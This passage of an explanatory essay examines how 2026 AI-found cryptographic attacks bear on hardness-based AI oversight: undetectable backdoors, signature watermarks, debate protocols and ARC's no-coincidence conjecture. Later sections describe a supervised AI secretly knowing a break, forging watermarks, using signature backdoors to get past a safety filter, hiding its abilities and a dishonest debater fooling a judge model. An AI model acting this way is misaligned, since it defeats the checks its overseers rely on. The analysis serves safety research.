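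The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, ignoring smaller factors, as n^(p(k) × log n), where p is a polynomial and k is the number of blocks. For fixed k, this is quasi-polynomial in n. Several of the group's 21 cryptographers received the papers two weeks before publication.

Both standards fix n at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks. If p(k) were 1, the attack would take 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, steps. But the review group estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the attack to break the smallest versions of the standards, so the multiplier p(k) must be well above 15. Adding blocks increases it further, so the attack becomes relatively more efficient only if designers enlarge each block, which the standards don't do. At the sizes in use, older attacks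 need far fewer steps than the new one, though they are also far from feasible.

The group recommends continuing to adopt the new standards, because a large quantum computer could break the older systems with far less work. It expects someone to improve the lattice algorithm soon, but does not know whether improvements will make any practical scheme easier to break. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic tried to extend the attack to deployed schemes and failed. Anthropic still called the result "a limited signal" that people might find weaknesses in structured lattices later.

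Aaronson (2026) reacted more strongly in *Now It Can Be Told*. Writing before the papers appeared and assuming the result was correct, he said that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, the structured forms of learning with errors, could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. He added that researchers often improve an algorithm's constants. Years earlier, he had asked why standards bodies didn't accept larger keys in exchange for less structured lattices, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

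Aaronson and the review group differ mostly in emphasis. The group says the algorithm covers some versions of these problems, and it is mainly concerned with whether anyone can break a system in use. Aaronson is discussing the conjecture that the problems are hard as n grows, which the algorithm contradicts for the versions it covers. A system can remain unbroken even if that conjecture is false, but its users can no longer cite the conjecture as a reason to trust the system.

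The review group also mentions separate work that uses OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to attack structured lattices with ordinary computers. These attacks are only slightly faster than exponential time, but they show that a result in pure complexity theory can be applied to cryptography within weeks, even when the original algorithm is useless in practice.

### The undisclosed weaknesses

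In December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced weaknesses in deployed cryptography that may be the most important findings of the year, but outsiders can't yet judge them. The companies' researchers found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies say the weaknesses are unrelated to the November lattice papers, but they haven't named an algorithm or explained their methods, and they are keeping the exact discovery dates secret.

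The companies' advice suggests a problem with some older public-key method. They support a faster move to the post-quantum standards and plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. Those standards replace public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic curves but not ciphers like AES, so the advice would make little sense if the weaknesses were in those ciphers. It isn't clear from the advice which method is affected or how serious the problem is. "Weakness" could mean anything from the loss of a few bits to a practical attack on short keys.

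Secrecy makes the public record a poor guide to what AI systems can break. Even the published results were secret for a while. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June and everyone else on 28 July. The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis stayed private for ten days, and the lattice papers for at least two weeks. The companies say only that the December discoveries were made in "recent months". Anyone who relied on published attacks during these periods had out-of-date information, as DES users did when IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis and they didn't.

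Some of this secrecy is justified, since publishing a practical attack before people can replace the affected systems would help criminals. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies argue in a joint statement that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They are also strengthening safeguards against using their models to attack common cryptography, which may make it harder for outside researchers to test the same systems.

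Saying too little can also cause problems. Rumours spread for more than a week before the lattice papers appeared, and Aaronson wrote that he could neither dismiss nor trace the more alarming ones. The Block quotes Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer with an advance copy, asking why people like him had to reassure the public that major cryptocurrencies weren't affected.

### Checking the results

Some attacks are easy to check. To test the attacks on HAWK's smallest version or on 13-round LEA, a researcher can pick a random key, run the program and see whether it recovers the key. Nobody can run the 7-round AES attack, so someone has to check the reasoning and the estimate of the computing resources it needs by hand. Mythos took about a week to develop that attack. Anthropic's researchers, who weren't cryptographers, then spent several hundred hours learning enough to check it and write it up.

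Green considers this kind of checking the main bottleneck. In his experience, models have become good at producing real results but are much better at producing wrong ones that look real. Impagliazzo told The Standard that AI may soon do most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain, at least until the models improve again.

Machine-checked proofs remove much of the work of checking proofs by hand. *Beyond LWE* (2026) reports that Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a gap in Yilei Chen's 2024 claim about learning with errors. Lean would have rejected a proof with a gap like that. Anthropic released Lean proofs of its main lattice claims along with the papers, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*.

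People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly slower running time than the accompanying paper, but one that is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. A proof about running times for large n also doesn't give the resources needed for an attack at n = 256. For the lattice algorithm, the review group used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate those resources. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, Ryan told the Wall Street Journal that such findings are hard to verify because the computers needed to run the attacks don't exist yet.

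This bottleneck slows defenders more than attackers. A standards body needs to know whether an attack works, what resources it requires and which other schemes it affects. An attacker who forges a signature can see at once whether it passes verification, and doesn't need to understand why the attack works. Slow checking therefore gives little protection against an AI system that has a practical attack and a real key to try it on.

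### Results that make hardness more credible

AI systems have also produced evidence that some problems are hard. Three of Anthropic's four lattice papers increased the company's confidence in unstructured lattices. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the papers relate lattice problems to one another and refine estimates of how well existing attacks work. The review group considers these findings, and Anthropic's failure to improve any attack on mainstream unstructured schemes, meaningful evidence that such schemes can resist quantum computers.

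The proofs that VP ≠ VNP go further, because they establish a limit on computation without assuming anything unproven. The limit concerns the permanent of a square grid of numbers. For a 2 × 2 grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13 × 13 grid, each has more than six billion terms when written out in full. The determinant can still be computed quickly because its minus signs allow terms to cancel. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent has no such shortcut.

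Claude's 70-page proof shows that no method built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an m × m matrix in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with m. kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* adds that a similar limit holds for a polynomial describing the round trips through a network that visit every point once. This second limit applies over every field, or number system that allows division. Both limits also cover methods that only approximate the polynomials in an algebraic sense. The Lean version of the proof is about 73,000 lines long, and NDTV reports that a second, independently written program also checked the proof.

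This theorem has no direct consequence for cryptography. It covers one way of computing, while an ordinary program can also inspect individual bits and branch on them. It also concerns the worst case, while a one-way function must be hard to invert on random outputs. The result matters here mainly because researchers had failed to prove this kind of limit for 47 years. If AI systems can prove that the permanent is hard for such methods, they may eventually prove some of the conjectures that cryptographers now assume. They are much further from doing so than from finding faster attacks, since a proof of security must rule out every attack.

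### Whether the odds have changed

The low cost of the July attacks is the first reason to have less confidence in hardness conjectures. People trust most of these conjectures because a fairly small number of skilled people have tried to break them and failed. If a publishable attack takes only $100,000 and a week, and the person in charge needn't be a specialist, far more schemes will receive serious attention. Anthropic says its models went within a year from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws in expert designs.

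The HAWK attack also required no new mathematics. Green points out that the model combined well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Many breaks found by humans could have happened earlier in the same way. SIDH, for example, could have been broken sooner if a cryptographer had noticed Kani's theorem. A system that has read both literatures could make such connections much sooner. Schemes that have survived mainly because nobody tried the right combination of known ideas are therefore less safe than their age suggests.

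Two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same day, and both later proved VP ≠ VNP and found weaknesses in deployed cryptography. Their models may have had similar training data, so the discoveries may not have been fully independent. But the overlap suggests that any sufficiently capable model could have produced these results. A third company or a government with a similar model might make the same discoveries and keep them secret.

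Still, most of the cryptography in use has held up so far. Full AES is intact, and the gains against some other designs were small. One weakened scheme among nine third-round candidates is not unusual compared with earlier competitions, where people broke more than a third of the schemes NIST selected for the second round. Green argued in July that AI systems were applying known techniques well but hadn't shown the groundbreaking intuition needed for real progress against ordinary ciphers. The October and November results weaken that argument because they solved problems that experts had studied for decades, although neither result concerned ciphers.

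A failed attack is evidence that a scheme is secure, and it is stronger evidence if the search was likely to find any weakness that existed. Suppose a scheme has a 10% chance of having a practical weakness. If an AI search would find such a weakness half the time and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. If the search would find it only one time in twenty, the chance falls only to about 9.5%. It is hard to know how likely a search was to succeed. In Anthropic's own account, one copy of the model dismissed the idea that weakened HAWK, and early runs on AES stopped because the model judged progress impossible. Without the researcher's encouragement, those runs would have looked like evidence that there was nothing left to find.

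The review group asked AI companies to publish which cryptographic systems resisted their models' attacks, what the companies tried and how much effort they spent on each. A system's survival would then be far stronger evidence of its security. The public now sees only a selection of successes and a few general statements about failures, so nobody outside the companies can calculate how often their models succeed.

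Goldwasser (2026), who helped prove the backdoor theorems, gives the most optimistic reading. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* argues that the foundations of digital security are not crumbling and that AI is a welcome new way to test them. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells products for computing on encrypted data, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in cryptography. Her argument is sound for cryptography as a whole, because designers can replace schemes that fail. It is less reassuring about any particular scheme, since AI testing strengthened the case for unstructured lattices but left little reason to use HAWK.

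Yael Tauman Kalai, a member of the review group and a co-author of *How to Avoid Debate*, told Hindustan Times that nothing had changed for security in practice after the lattice papers. She also said, "We should really think very hard about the assumptions we are using." Both remarks fit the evidence published by the end of November, which did not make it practical to break any deployed system but gave reason to trust newer and more structured assumptions less.

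The December weaknesses could justify a larger change. They concern cryptography in current use, and the companies' advice suggests they lie in public-key methods that people have tried to break for decades. If they are serious weaknesses in factoring or elliptic curves, even forty years of failed human attacks were poor evidence about what an AI system could find.

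## What each argument loses if its assumption is false

The theorems behind these oversight arguments have the form "if problem X is hard, then Y". If someone finds a fast algorithm for X, the theorem is still true but no longer supports Y, though Y may still hold for some other reason.

The black-box backdoor in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* requires a secure digital signature scheme. If no such scheme existed, a trainer could still make a model respond to any input containing a secret 128-bit password. An inspector who can only query the model has about one chance in 3 × 10²⁶ of hitting the password in a trillion tries. Extra computing power doesn't improve those odds, so the backdoor would stay hidden from this inspector even if P = NP. But the trainer would lose the signature scheme's protection against copying, because anyone who saw one triggering input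 could reuse its password.

Some arguments depend on a chain of conjectures. The backdoor in ReLU networks is undetectable if sparse principal component analysis is hard, and that problem is hard if the planted clique conjecture is true. A fast algorithm for sparse principal component analysis would let inspectors detect the backdoor, but one for planted clique might only remove the proof that they can't, because the reduction from planted clique to sparse principal component analysis doesn't work in reverse.

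The damage also depends on how much cryptography fails at once. Losing learning with errors (LWE) would be serious because, according to *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, a response to Yilei Chen's mistaken 2024 claim, most of the post-quantum algorithms NIST had selected rely on LWE, as do some methods of computing on encrypted data. Gluch and Goldwasser's proof that detection can be harder than mitigation assumes encryption of that kind, so it might need a new basis. But signatures would survive, because people can build them from a hash function alone. The Block reports that the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake thought Anthropic's lattice papers vindicated Bitcoin's and Ethereum's plans to use only hash-based signatures. Every signature scheme and pseudorandom function would fail only if one-way functions did not exist.

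A trainer who wants to hide a backdoor needs only one problem that is still hard and can choose which one, while an overseer who already uses a watermark needs that particular scheme to be secure. If a single problem turns out to be easy, this therefore tends to weaken an overseer's guarantees more than it weakens the claim that backdoors can be undetectable.

### Three forms of dependence

In a conditional guarantee, hardness protects the overseer. Suppose a company uses a signature-based watermark and somebody publishes a way to forge the signatures. The watermark on a newly found memo then proves nothing until the company changes schemes. A watermark on a memo dated last year proves nothing either, because anyone can now forge a memo with that date. The company can rely only on texts it stored safely before anyone had the attack. Computationally sound proofs fail in much the same way,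 although a proof the verifier accepted earlier is still good evidence if nobody was secretly using the attack at the time.

In a conditional impossibility, the overseer fails because a problem is hard to solve. A fast algorithm for that problem may therefore help, but only an inspector who knows it and has the resources to run it on a model of the size in question. If Daniel Simon's August claim, described in *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems*, had been correct, the bank in the loan example would still have needed a large quantum computer to detect a cosine backdoor, and nobody has one. The bank could have kept the model's weights and checked them years later, but malicious trainers could meanwhile have switched to a backdoor based on a different problem.

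Other plans have a feasibility requirement, meaning they work only if some task is easy enough for the overseer's side. Prover–estimator debate, for example, requires that training can find a good strategy for the estimator. A new algorithm can help such a plan, while a proof that the task is hard could rule it out. AI systems have begun to produce hardness proofs, such as those showing that VP ≠ VNP, though that result doesn't rule out any of the plans discussed here.

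### The findings of 2026, case by case

The table matches each argument with the most relevant result from 2026.

| Argument | What it needs | Most relevant finding | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor, inspector can only query | Some secure signature scheme | Attack on HAWK | None, because other schemes remain |
| Backdoor in cosine networks | Continuous LWE is hard | Lattice papers | Slightly more support |
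| Backdoor in ReLU networks | Sparse principal component analysis is hard | Counterexample to the low-degree conjecture | Less support, but no detection method |
| Watermark using a pseudorandom function | The chosen function is secure | Attack on 7 rounds of AES | None in practice if the function is full AES |
| Watermark using pseudorandom codes | LPN is hard, and often planted XOR too | None | Unchanged, but already weak at practical sizes |
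| Publicly checkable watermark using BLS signatures | Certain elliptic curves resist attack | Undisclosed December weaknesses | Unknown, possibly serious |
| Succinct arguments | Collisions are infeasible to find | Small gains against SHA-1 and Poseidon | Little, if the hash function is a stronger one |
| Doubly-efficient debate | An honest debater who can predict human judgements | None | None |

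Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices doesn't apply to the cosine backdoor, because it depends on algebraic symmetry that the random weights in a cosine network lack. The evidence that continuous LWE is hard comes from worst-case problems on unstructured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group judged that Anthropic's other findings strengthen the theoretical case for cryptography based on these lattices. So the papers made it slightly more likely that this backdoor is undetectable, even though they slightly weakened the case for the American standards.

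Even with a worst-case reduction, a hardness conjecture still depends on the worst-case problem being hard. The cr.yp.to blog quotes someone who defended ML-KEM in June 2026 partly because the structured version of LWE has a worst-case reduction, which RSA and elliptic curves never had. Five months later, Anthropic published an algorithm for some of the structured lattice problems themselves. Someone could find a similar algorithm for unstructured lattice problems.

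The reductions behind LWE and continuous LWE are also quantum. Regev points out this limitation for LWE in *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (2024, first published in 2005). If quantum computers could solve the underlying lattice problems quickly, the reductions would no longer be evidence that LWE is hard, though an inspector with ordinary computers might still be unable to solve it. The reductions also provide little evidence about small models. For a loan form with a few dozen numbers, an inspector may be able to search for the secret direction, however hard the problem becomes as n grows.

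The attack on HAWK affects guarantees and impossibility results differently. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the NIST competition in July. A trainer who planned to build a backdoor from HAWK signatures could switch to another scheme, and the same theorem would apply. An overseer who had chosen HAWK for a watermark would have needed to replace it, though nobody could yet forge signatures at the sizes intended for real use.

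The publicly checkable watermark of Fairoze and colleagues is more vulnerable. Their theorem works with other signature schemes, but their implementation uses BLS signatures. If the December weaknesses affect the elliptic curves behind BLS, a company could switch to ML-DSA, which the joint statement from OpenAI and Anthropic implies is unaffected. The theorem would still hold, but ML-DSA signatures are so long that the company would have no publicly checkable watermark for text as short as a memo.

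### A plan that needs explanations to exist

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, wants to find explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does. A program would use these explanations, so people wouldn't have to understand them. For example, the program could estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic, even if nobody has ever seen it do so. The plan works only if such explanations exist and are short enough to use.

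The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* bases this hope on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For instance, if 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

To make this precise, the center uses reversible circuits, which are built from small steps that can each be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. The inputs and outputs are strings of 3n bits. A circuit counts as surprising if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If a circuit shuffled strings at random, each of those inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. About 1,024 of them should do so, and the chance that none would is about 1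 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits are surprising for a simple reason, such as one that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checking program V, which reads a circuit and a string of advice, with two properties:

- For every surprising circuit, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

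The 99% figure matters because a V that never accepted an unsurprising circuit would prove NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists and the center think is false. Any logical formula in n variables can be turned into a circuit that reads the first n bits of a string as values for those variables, flips the last n bits if the formula is false for those values, and otherwise changes nothing. This circuit is surprising exactly when no values satisfy the formula. If V never accepted an unsurprising circuit, its advice strings would therefore be short certificates that formulas can't be satisfied. Every "no" answer to an NP problem would then have a short certificate, which is what NP = coNP means.

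The evidence for the weaker conjecture is thin. The center believes it mainly because of the same intuition that led Gowers to his principle. Researchers have also proved a simpler version about triangles in random graphs, which one of them describes in the discussion of *a computational no coincidence principle*. If a graph has three groups of 10,000 points each, and any two points in different groups are joined with probability 1/100, it should have about a million triangles. Ignoring constant factors, the theorem covers graphs with well over ten million. Short advice can explain such an excess to a checker that runs in time proportional to the number of edges, which is too little time to count the triangles. The center concluded that the proof worked for an uninteresting reason and moved on to circuits.

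According to the same discussion, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. The sceptical notes *refuting NCP* suggest that the principle holds for many "squishy" (roughly compressible) systems but fails in general. *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. This makes the conjecture easier to attack, because disproving any stronger version would disprove either the original or the extra assumption.

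The calculation that surprising circuits are rare relies on a conjecture that no efficient algorithm can tell random reversible circuits from random permutations. If that conjecture is false, surprising circuits might still be rare, but the center would need another reason to think so. If P = NP, V could check the property without the advice. The center's own conjecture would then be true as long as surprising circuits were rare, but we would learn nothing about explanations from it.

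Whether the conjecture is true is an imperfect guide to whether the plan will work. A counterexample might be an artificial circuit that resembles no trained network, although the center says a refutation could make it change direction. Even if the conjecture is true, someone still has to find V and the advice. V can also accept circuits that aren't surprising. For example, the center estimates that a circuit that ignores the first third of its input and otherwise looks random has about a 37% chance of being surprising. V must accept the surprising ones and probably can't distinguish them from the rest. V is only required to reject random circuits, so an untrusted AI that designed its own circuit could try to make V accept that circuit for a misleading reason.

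The Alignment Research Center's current plan tries to obtain the advice during training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that most cryptographers believe in indistinguishability obfuscation, which could make a finished network's weights impossible to analyse efficiently. The center therefore hopes to record each new piece of structure as training adds it to the weights. An impossibility that depends on an unproven conjecture has thus helped shape the plan, which works only if this recording is feasible.

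### Debate when searching is easy

If P = NP and everyone had a practical algorithm for solving NP problems, the honest debater could find the flaw in the obfuscated argument that RSA-2048 is prime, and in any other argument whose steps a program can check. But the judge would need debaters less, because the judge could use the same algorithm to search for short proofs without their help.

Debate might still help with some questions. A fast algorithm for NP isn't known to give exact counts, so in the prime-counting example Bob might still not know which half of the range contains Alice's error. Human judgement would also still be scarce, because the algorithm can only search for answers that pass a test written as code. But a trained model that stands in for the human judge is such a test, so a dishonest debater could use the algorithm to search for statements that fool the model. The overseer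 would then have to rely more on real people to correct the model.

The outlook is better if both AI debaters can search easily but the judge can't. The honest debater can find a factor of RSA-2048, and the judge only has to check that it divides the number. The judge doesn't need to understand the factoring algorithm or even know that it exists. Debate can therefore help the overseer benefit from an AI system's secret knowledge, as long as the honest debater also has that knowledge and uses it.

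If only Alice has the algorithm, she can exploit Bob's uncertainty. In the prover–estimator example with one false subclaim among ten, she gained nothing on average only because neither debater could tell which one was false. If she can identify it, she can pick a true subclaim, say that Bob's 90% is too low, and gain 0.1 every time. The soundness theorem guarantees that Bob has a good strategy, which could include the same algorithm, but training might not find that strategy. Making both debaters copies of one model reduces this problem, although the overseer can't be sure that the copy playing Bob will use everything it has learned.

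### A break that only the AI knows

According to the joint statement from OpenAI and Anthropic, the weaknesses they found in deployed cryptography had always existed. Guarantees based on the affected schemes were therefore unsound even before the discovery, which only determined who could exploit the weaknesses. Anthropic gave advance copies of its July results to the American government and industry partners before the public knew about them. An AI system might similarly know of a weakness before its overseers do.

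When a hardness assumption is publicly broken, the overseer may gain something as well as lose something. Suppose a company's watermark uses lattice-based signatures, and one of its purchased models has a cosine backdoor whose concealment also depends on lattice problems being hard. If someone published a fast algorithm for lattice problems in general, forgers could fake the watermark, but inspectors could detect the backdoor. If only the supervised AI had the algorithm, the overseer would get the loss without the gain, because the AI could forge the watermark while the backdoor stayed hidden from everyone else.

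The AI could also take over backdoors that somebody else had planted. If a safety filter contains a signature backdoor, a supervised AI that can read the filter's weights and forge the signatures can get past the filter without the private key. Inspectors without the forging algorithm still couldn't produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

A secret break of a signature scheme can be hard to notice because forged signatures pass the same test as genuine ones. If the company's software keeps a complete record of everything it signs, a valid signature on an unrecorded passage must be a forgery, but the company still can't tell whether somebody stole the key or broke the signature scheme. Asking the AI to demonstrate an attack only works if the AI cooperates.

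Overseers can reset an AI system to an earlier state, which a bank can't do with human criminals. In a succinct argument, an overseer could save the AI's state after it sends the fingerprint of its proof, ask for some entries, restore the saved state, and ask for a different but overlapping set. If the AI gives two different entries for the same position and both match the fingerprint, it has revealed a collision. Security proofs use the same trick to turn a cheating prover into a collision-finder. Resetting the AI exposes cheating only if its two answers happen to conflict, and it can't expose a forged signature.

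Arguments that rely on statistical soundness aren't vulnerable to an AI secretly breaking a hardness conjecture. An AI with a fast algorithm for every NP problem still couldn't control the verifier's random choices in the sum-check protocol.

### Whether to be pessimistic about inspection anyway

One could still argue that overseers should assume backdoors are undetectable, because wrongly assuming this wastes effort on other precautions, while wrongly assuming that inspection works may lead them to deploy a dangerous model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* similarly concludes that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk of a backdoor.

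This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it doesn't need the theorem. It depends on how bad each of the two mistakes would be and how well inspection works in practice, so someone who makes it shouldn't become more pessimistic because continuous LWE looks harder than before. The downside of caution also varies. If obfuscation turned out to be impossible, the Alignment Research Center would have had one less reason to watch training, but watching would still give it information about the network's structure. A developer can watch its own model train, but a bank that buys a finished model can't.

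Pessimism does harm if it leads overseers to stop inspecting models, because many real backdoors may not be cryptographic. It can also push overseers towards signatures and other conditional guarantees, which could fail if someone has secretly broken the cryptography behind them. Overseers who want to prepare for the worst should assume that they will miss a well-hidden backdoor and that a capable AI may be able to forge the signatures they trust. They can still inspect the model if they don't treat a clean result as proof that it has no backdoor.

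## Estimating the discount and making it smaller

An overseer who relies on a signature or a hash function has to judge how likely the conjecture behind it is to fail. Cryptographers have argued for more than twenty years about which conjectures deserve trust, and a conjecture can meet one of their criteria but not another.

### Criteria for a good assumption

Moni Naor's 2003 paper *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* tells a story about two cryptographers, Alice and Bob. Alice has designed a signature scheme and says nobody can forge its signatures as long as a certain new problem is hard. But the problem looks so much like forging one of her signatures that Bob wonders whether she has just assumed the scheme is secure.

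Under Naor's test, an assumption is falsifiable if anyone who could break it could show this by solving a short public challenge. Factoring passes because a designer can publish the product of two large random primes, and anyone can check a claimed answer by multiplying. But an attack might work on only one product in a million, and a single random challenge would almost certainly miss those. Naor therefore suggests publishing a short hash value that millions of products share and accepting the factors of any of them. If five million products match, the chance that the attack works on none of them is below 1%.

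Signature schemes are harder to test directly. The standard definition lets attackers choose which messages they see signed, so no fixed puzzle captures it, and a tester may have to run the attacker's program. Naor therefore finds a security proof interesting when it derives a hard-to-test claim from an easy-to-test one. Other claims have no known test, often because they are claims that some program exists. One example is the Alignment Research Center's no-coincidence conjecture, which is that a suitable checking program exists. No collection of puzzling circuits can rule out every possible program.

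The claim that a backdoor is undetectable is easier to test. Adapting one of Naor's examples, a referee could publish 1,000 pairs of models, each with a clean model and a backdoored one in random order. A detector that is right 60% of the time would get at least 550 pairs right more than 99.9% of the time, while someone guessing would do so less than 0.1% of the time. However, everyone would have to trust the referee to keep the answers secret.

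A challenge also works only if whoever can solve it is willing to reveal the solution. Human cryptanalysts gain money or reputation by announcing a break, but an AI system that hoped to forge signatures later would gain more by staying quiet. An unsolved challenge is therefore weak evidence about a system that might hide its abilities. Naor also notes that his classification doesn't account for how long people have studied an assumption.

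*Cryptographic Assumptions* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2015) responded to a sharp rise in new assumptions. Its main principle is that an assumption should be independent of the scheme that uses it. If designers could assume whatever their scheme needed, users would learn nothing from a proof of security. Continuous LWE and the planted clique conjecture meet this standard, since researchers can state and study both without mentioning backdoors. An assumption that nobody can forge a particular watermark does not, because it refers to the scheme it is meant to support.

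Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have made the sharpest criticism. Their paper *The brave new world of bodacious assumptions in cryptography* (2010) described a "menagerie of ornate and bizarre mathematical problems" behind many published proofs. Their *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019) listed cases in which such problems turned out to be much easier than their proposers thought. In one, attackers recovered keys in a few seconds at sizes meant to give 128 bits of security.

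They also explain why an exotic assumption can survive because few people try to break it. A fast algorithm for the underlying problem may invalidate a scheme's security proof without breaking the scheme. The designers can then publish a new proof based on a slightly different problem, and few researchers will spend months on an attack that can be sidestepped that way. AI systems could do this work instead. A company that wants to use planted XOR in a watermark can pay for a serious AI attack on it first, perhaps for about as much as the attack on HAWK cost.

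In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) rejected an earlier article by Koblitz and Menezes as philosophically flawed and said it felt ridiculous to have to answer it. They disagree less in practice than this suggests. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs rule out whole categories of attack and make designers state their claims precisely, but they prefer to call these proofs "arguments". They also worry less than many theorists about proofs that treat a hash function as random, because the only failures they knew of were contrived. The 2025 attack on the Fiat–Shamir method also uses contrived programs, though against a standard proof system.

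Bernstein wants numbers for whole systems. The cr.yp.to blog shows how a narrow claim can leave out risks. In June 2026 a supporter of ML-KEM wrote that no known cryptanalysis exploited its module structure to do better than general lattice attacks at the sizes in use. "Known" excludes future attacks, "cryptanalysis" usually excludes software flaws, and the comparison excludes every improvement in general lattice attacks. The claim was also out of date, because a paper from February had reported using the module structure to save a few bits.

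Suppose a safety case depends on signed logs of what an AI agent did. Naor's criterion requires a public challenge, and Goldwasser and Kalai's requires a hard problem that has nothing to do with logging. Koblitz and Menezes would want evidence that people had studied the problem for years, and a proof about the logging system as built. Bernstein would want to know how often comparable systems had failed. A good safety case can meet all of these demands, and meeting only some of them isn't enough. Planted XOR, for example, can be stated without mentioning watermarks, and anyone can set puzzles based on it, but few people have tried to solve them.

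### A survival estimate

None of these criteria gives the probability that a hardness-based argument works. A rough upper bound is the chance that its assumption holds for as long as the overseer needs it, multiplied by the chance that, if it does, the real system matches the one in the proof. The actual probability may be lower because most arguments have other premises too.

In the simplest model of the first factor, an unbroken assumption has the same chance of failing in each short interval. If the yearly failure rate is h, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−hT). The rates in the table are illustrative.

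| Yearly break rate h | 1 year | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 3% | 97% | 74% | 41% |
| 10% | 90% | 37% | 5% |

If AI systems multiplied a 1% annual failure rate by ten, an assumption's chance of surviving ten years would fall from about 90% to 37%. The same increase matters much less to an overseer who needs the assumption for only three months, since its chance of surviving that long would still be about 97.5%.

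The history of a single scheme provides little evidence about h. AES, published in 1998, has survived for 28 years. If its yearly break rate had been 10.7%, it would have had about a 5% chance of lasting that long. So by the usual 95% standard, its record rules out only rates above about 10.7%. Anyone who believes the rate is 1% or lower must rely on other evidence, such as how attacks on shortened versions have progressed or how similar ciphers have fared. For comparison, the NIST submissions that survived the first round had a yearly break rate of about 6%.

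Secret attacks lengthen the period in which a break could be found. Suppose every break becomes public five years after the best-informed attacker finds it. If nobody has announced a break today, an attacker may still have found one in the past five years. An overseer who needs ten more years of security is therefore exposed to 15 years of possible discoveries. This lowers the chance of survival from 90% to 86% if h is 1%, and from 37% to 22% if h is 10%.

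A conclusion can also be true even if an assumption behind it fails. Let s be the chance that the argument works, and c the chance that its conclusion is true even if the argument fails. Confidence in the conclusion is then s + (1 − s)c, so the discount is (1 − s)(1 − c). Suppose s is 80% and the conclusion is that an AI won't forge a company's watermark. If an AI that could forge it would do so 80% of the time, c is 20% and the discount is 16 percentage points. Now suppose s is still 80%, but the conclusion is that a bank can't find a hidden backdoor. If the bank would have a 90% chance of missing it even after someone solved the underlying problem, because the bank lacks the algorithm or the hardware, c is 90% and the discount is only two points.

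### Where a constant rate misleads

Break rates usually fall with age, partly because weak schemes fail early and strong ones remain. If half of 100 new schemes are weak, with a break rate of 30% a year, and half are strong, with a rate of 0.5%, the average rate starts at about 15%. After ten years, only two or three weak schemes and about 48 strong ones remain, so the average rate is about 2%, even though no scheme has become stronger.

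This changes the forecast for AI. Suppose that AI systems now make every attack ten times as likely. The few weak schemes would fail almost at once and the strong ones would then fail at 5% a year, so about 58% of the surviving schemes would last another decade. Multiplying the 2% rate by ten and holding it constant would give only 14%. Heavier scrutiny may cause a wave of breaks followed by a calmer period, and a scheme that survives the wave deserves more trust than it had before.

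That forecast assumes that AI systems find the same kinds of attack as people, only sooner. If they can also find attacks that no person would ever have found, decades of human attempts to break schemes haven't removed the ones vulnerable to those attacks. An old scheme could then be about as exposed as a new one.

Discoveries also arrive in bursts. One idea can break several schemes, and a new AI model can produce several ideas within a month. An overseer who plans to replace a broken scheme should consider the chance that the obvious replacement will fail in the same month.

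When the rate is uncertain, using its average understates the chance that the assumption survives. If an overseer thinks annual rates of 1% and 10% are equally likely, the chance of surviving ten years is the average of 90% and 37%, or about 64%. Using the average rate of 5.5% would give 58%. The gap grows over longer periods, because an assumption that survives that long probably had the low rate all along.

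### Combining assumptions

A designer can reduce the risk by making an attacker break two schemes instead of one. For example, a logging system could accept an entry only if it carries valid signatures from both schemes. If each scheme has a 10% chance of failing during the required period and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%.

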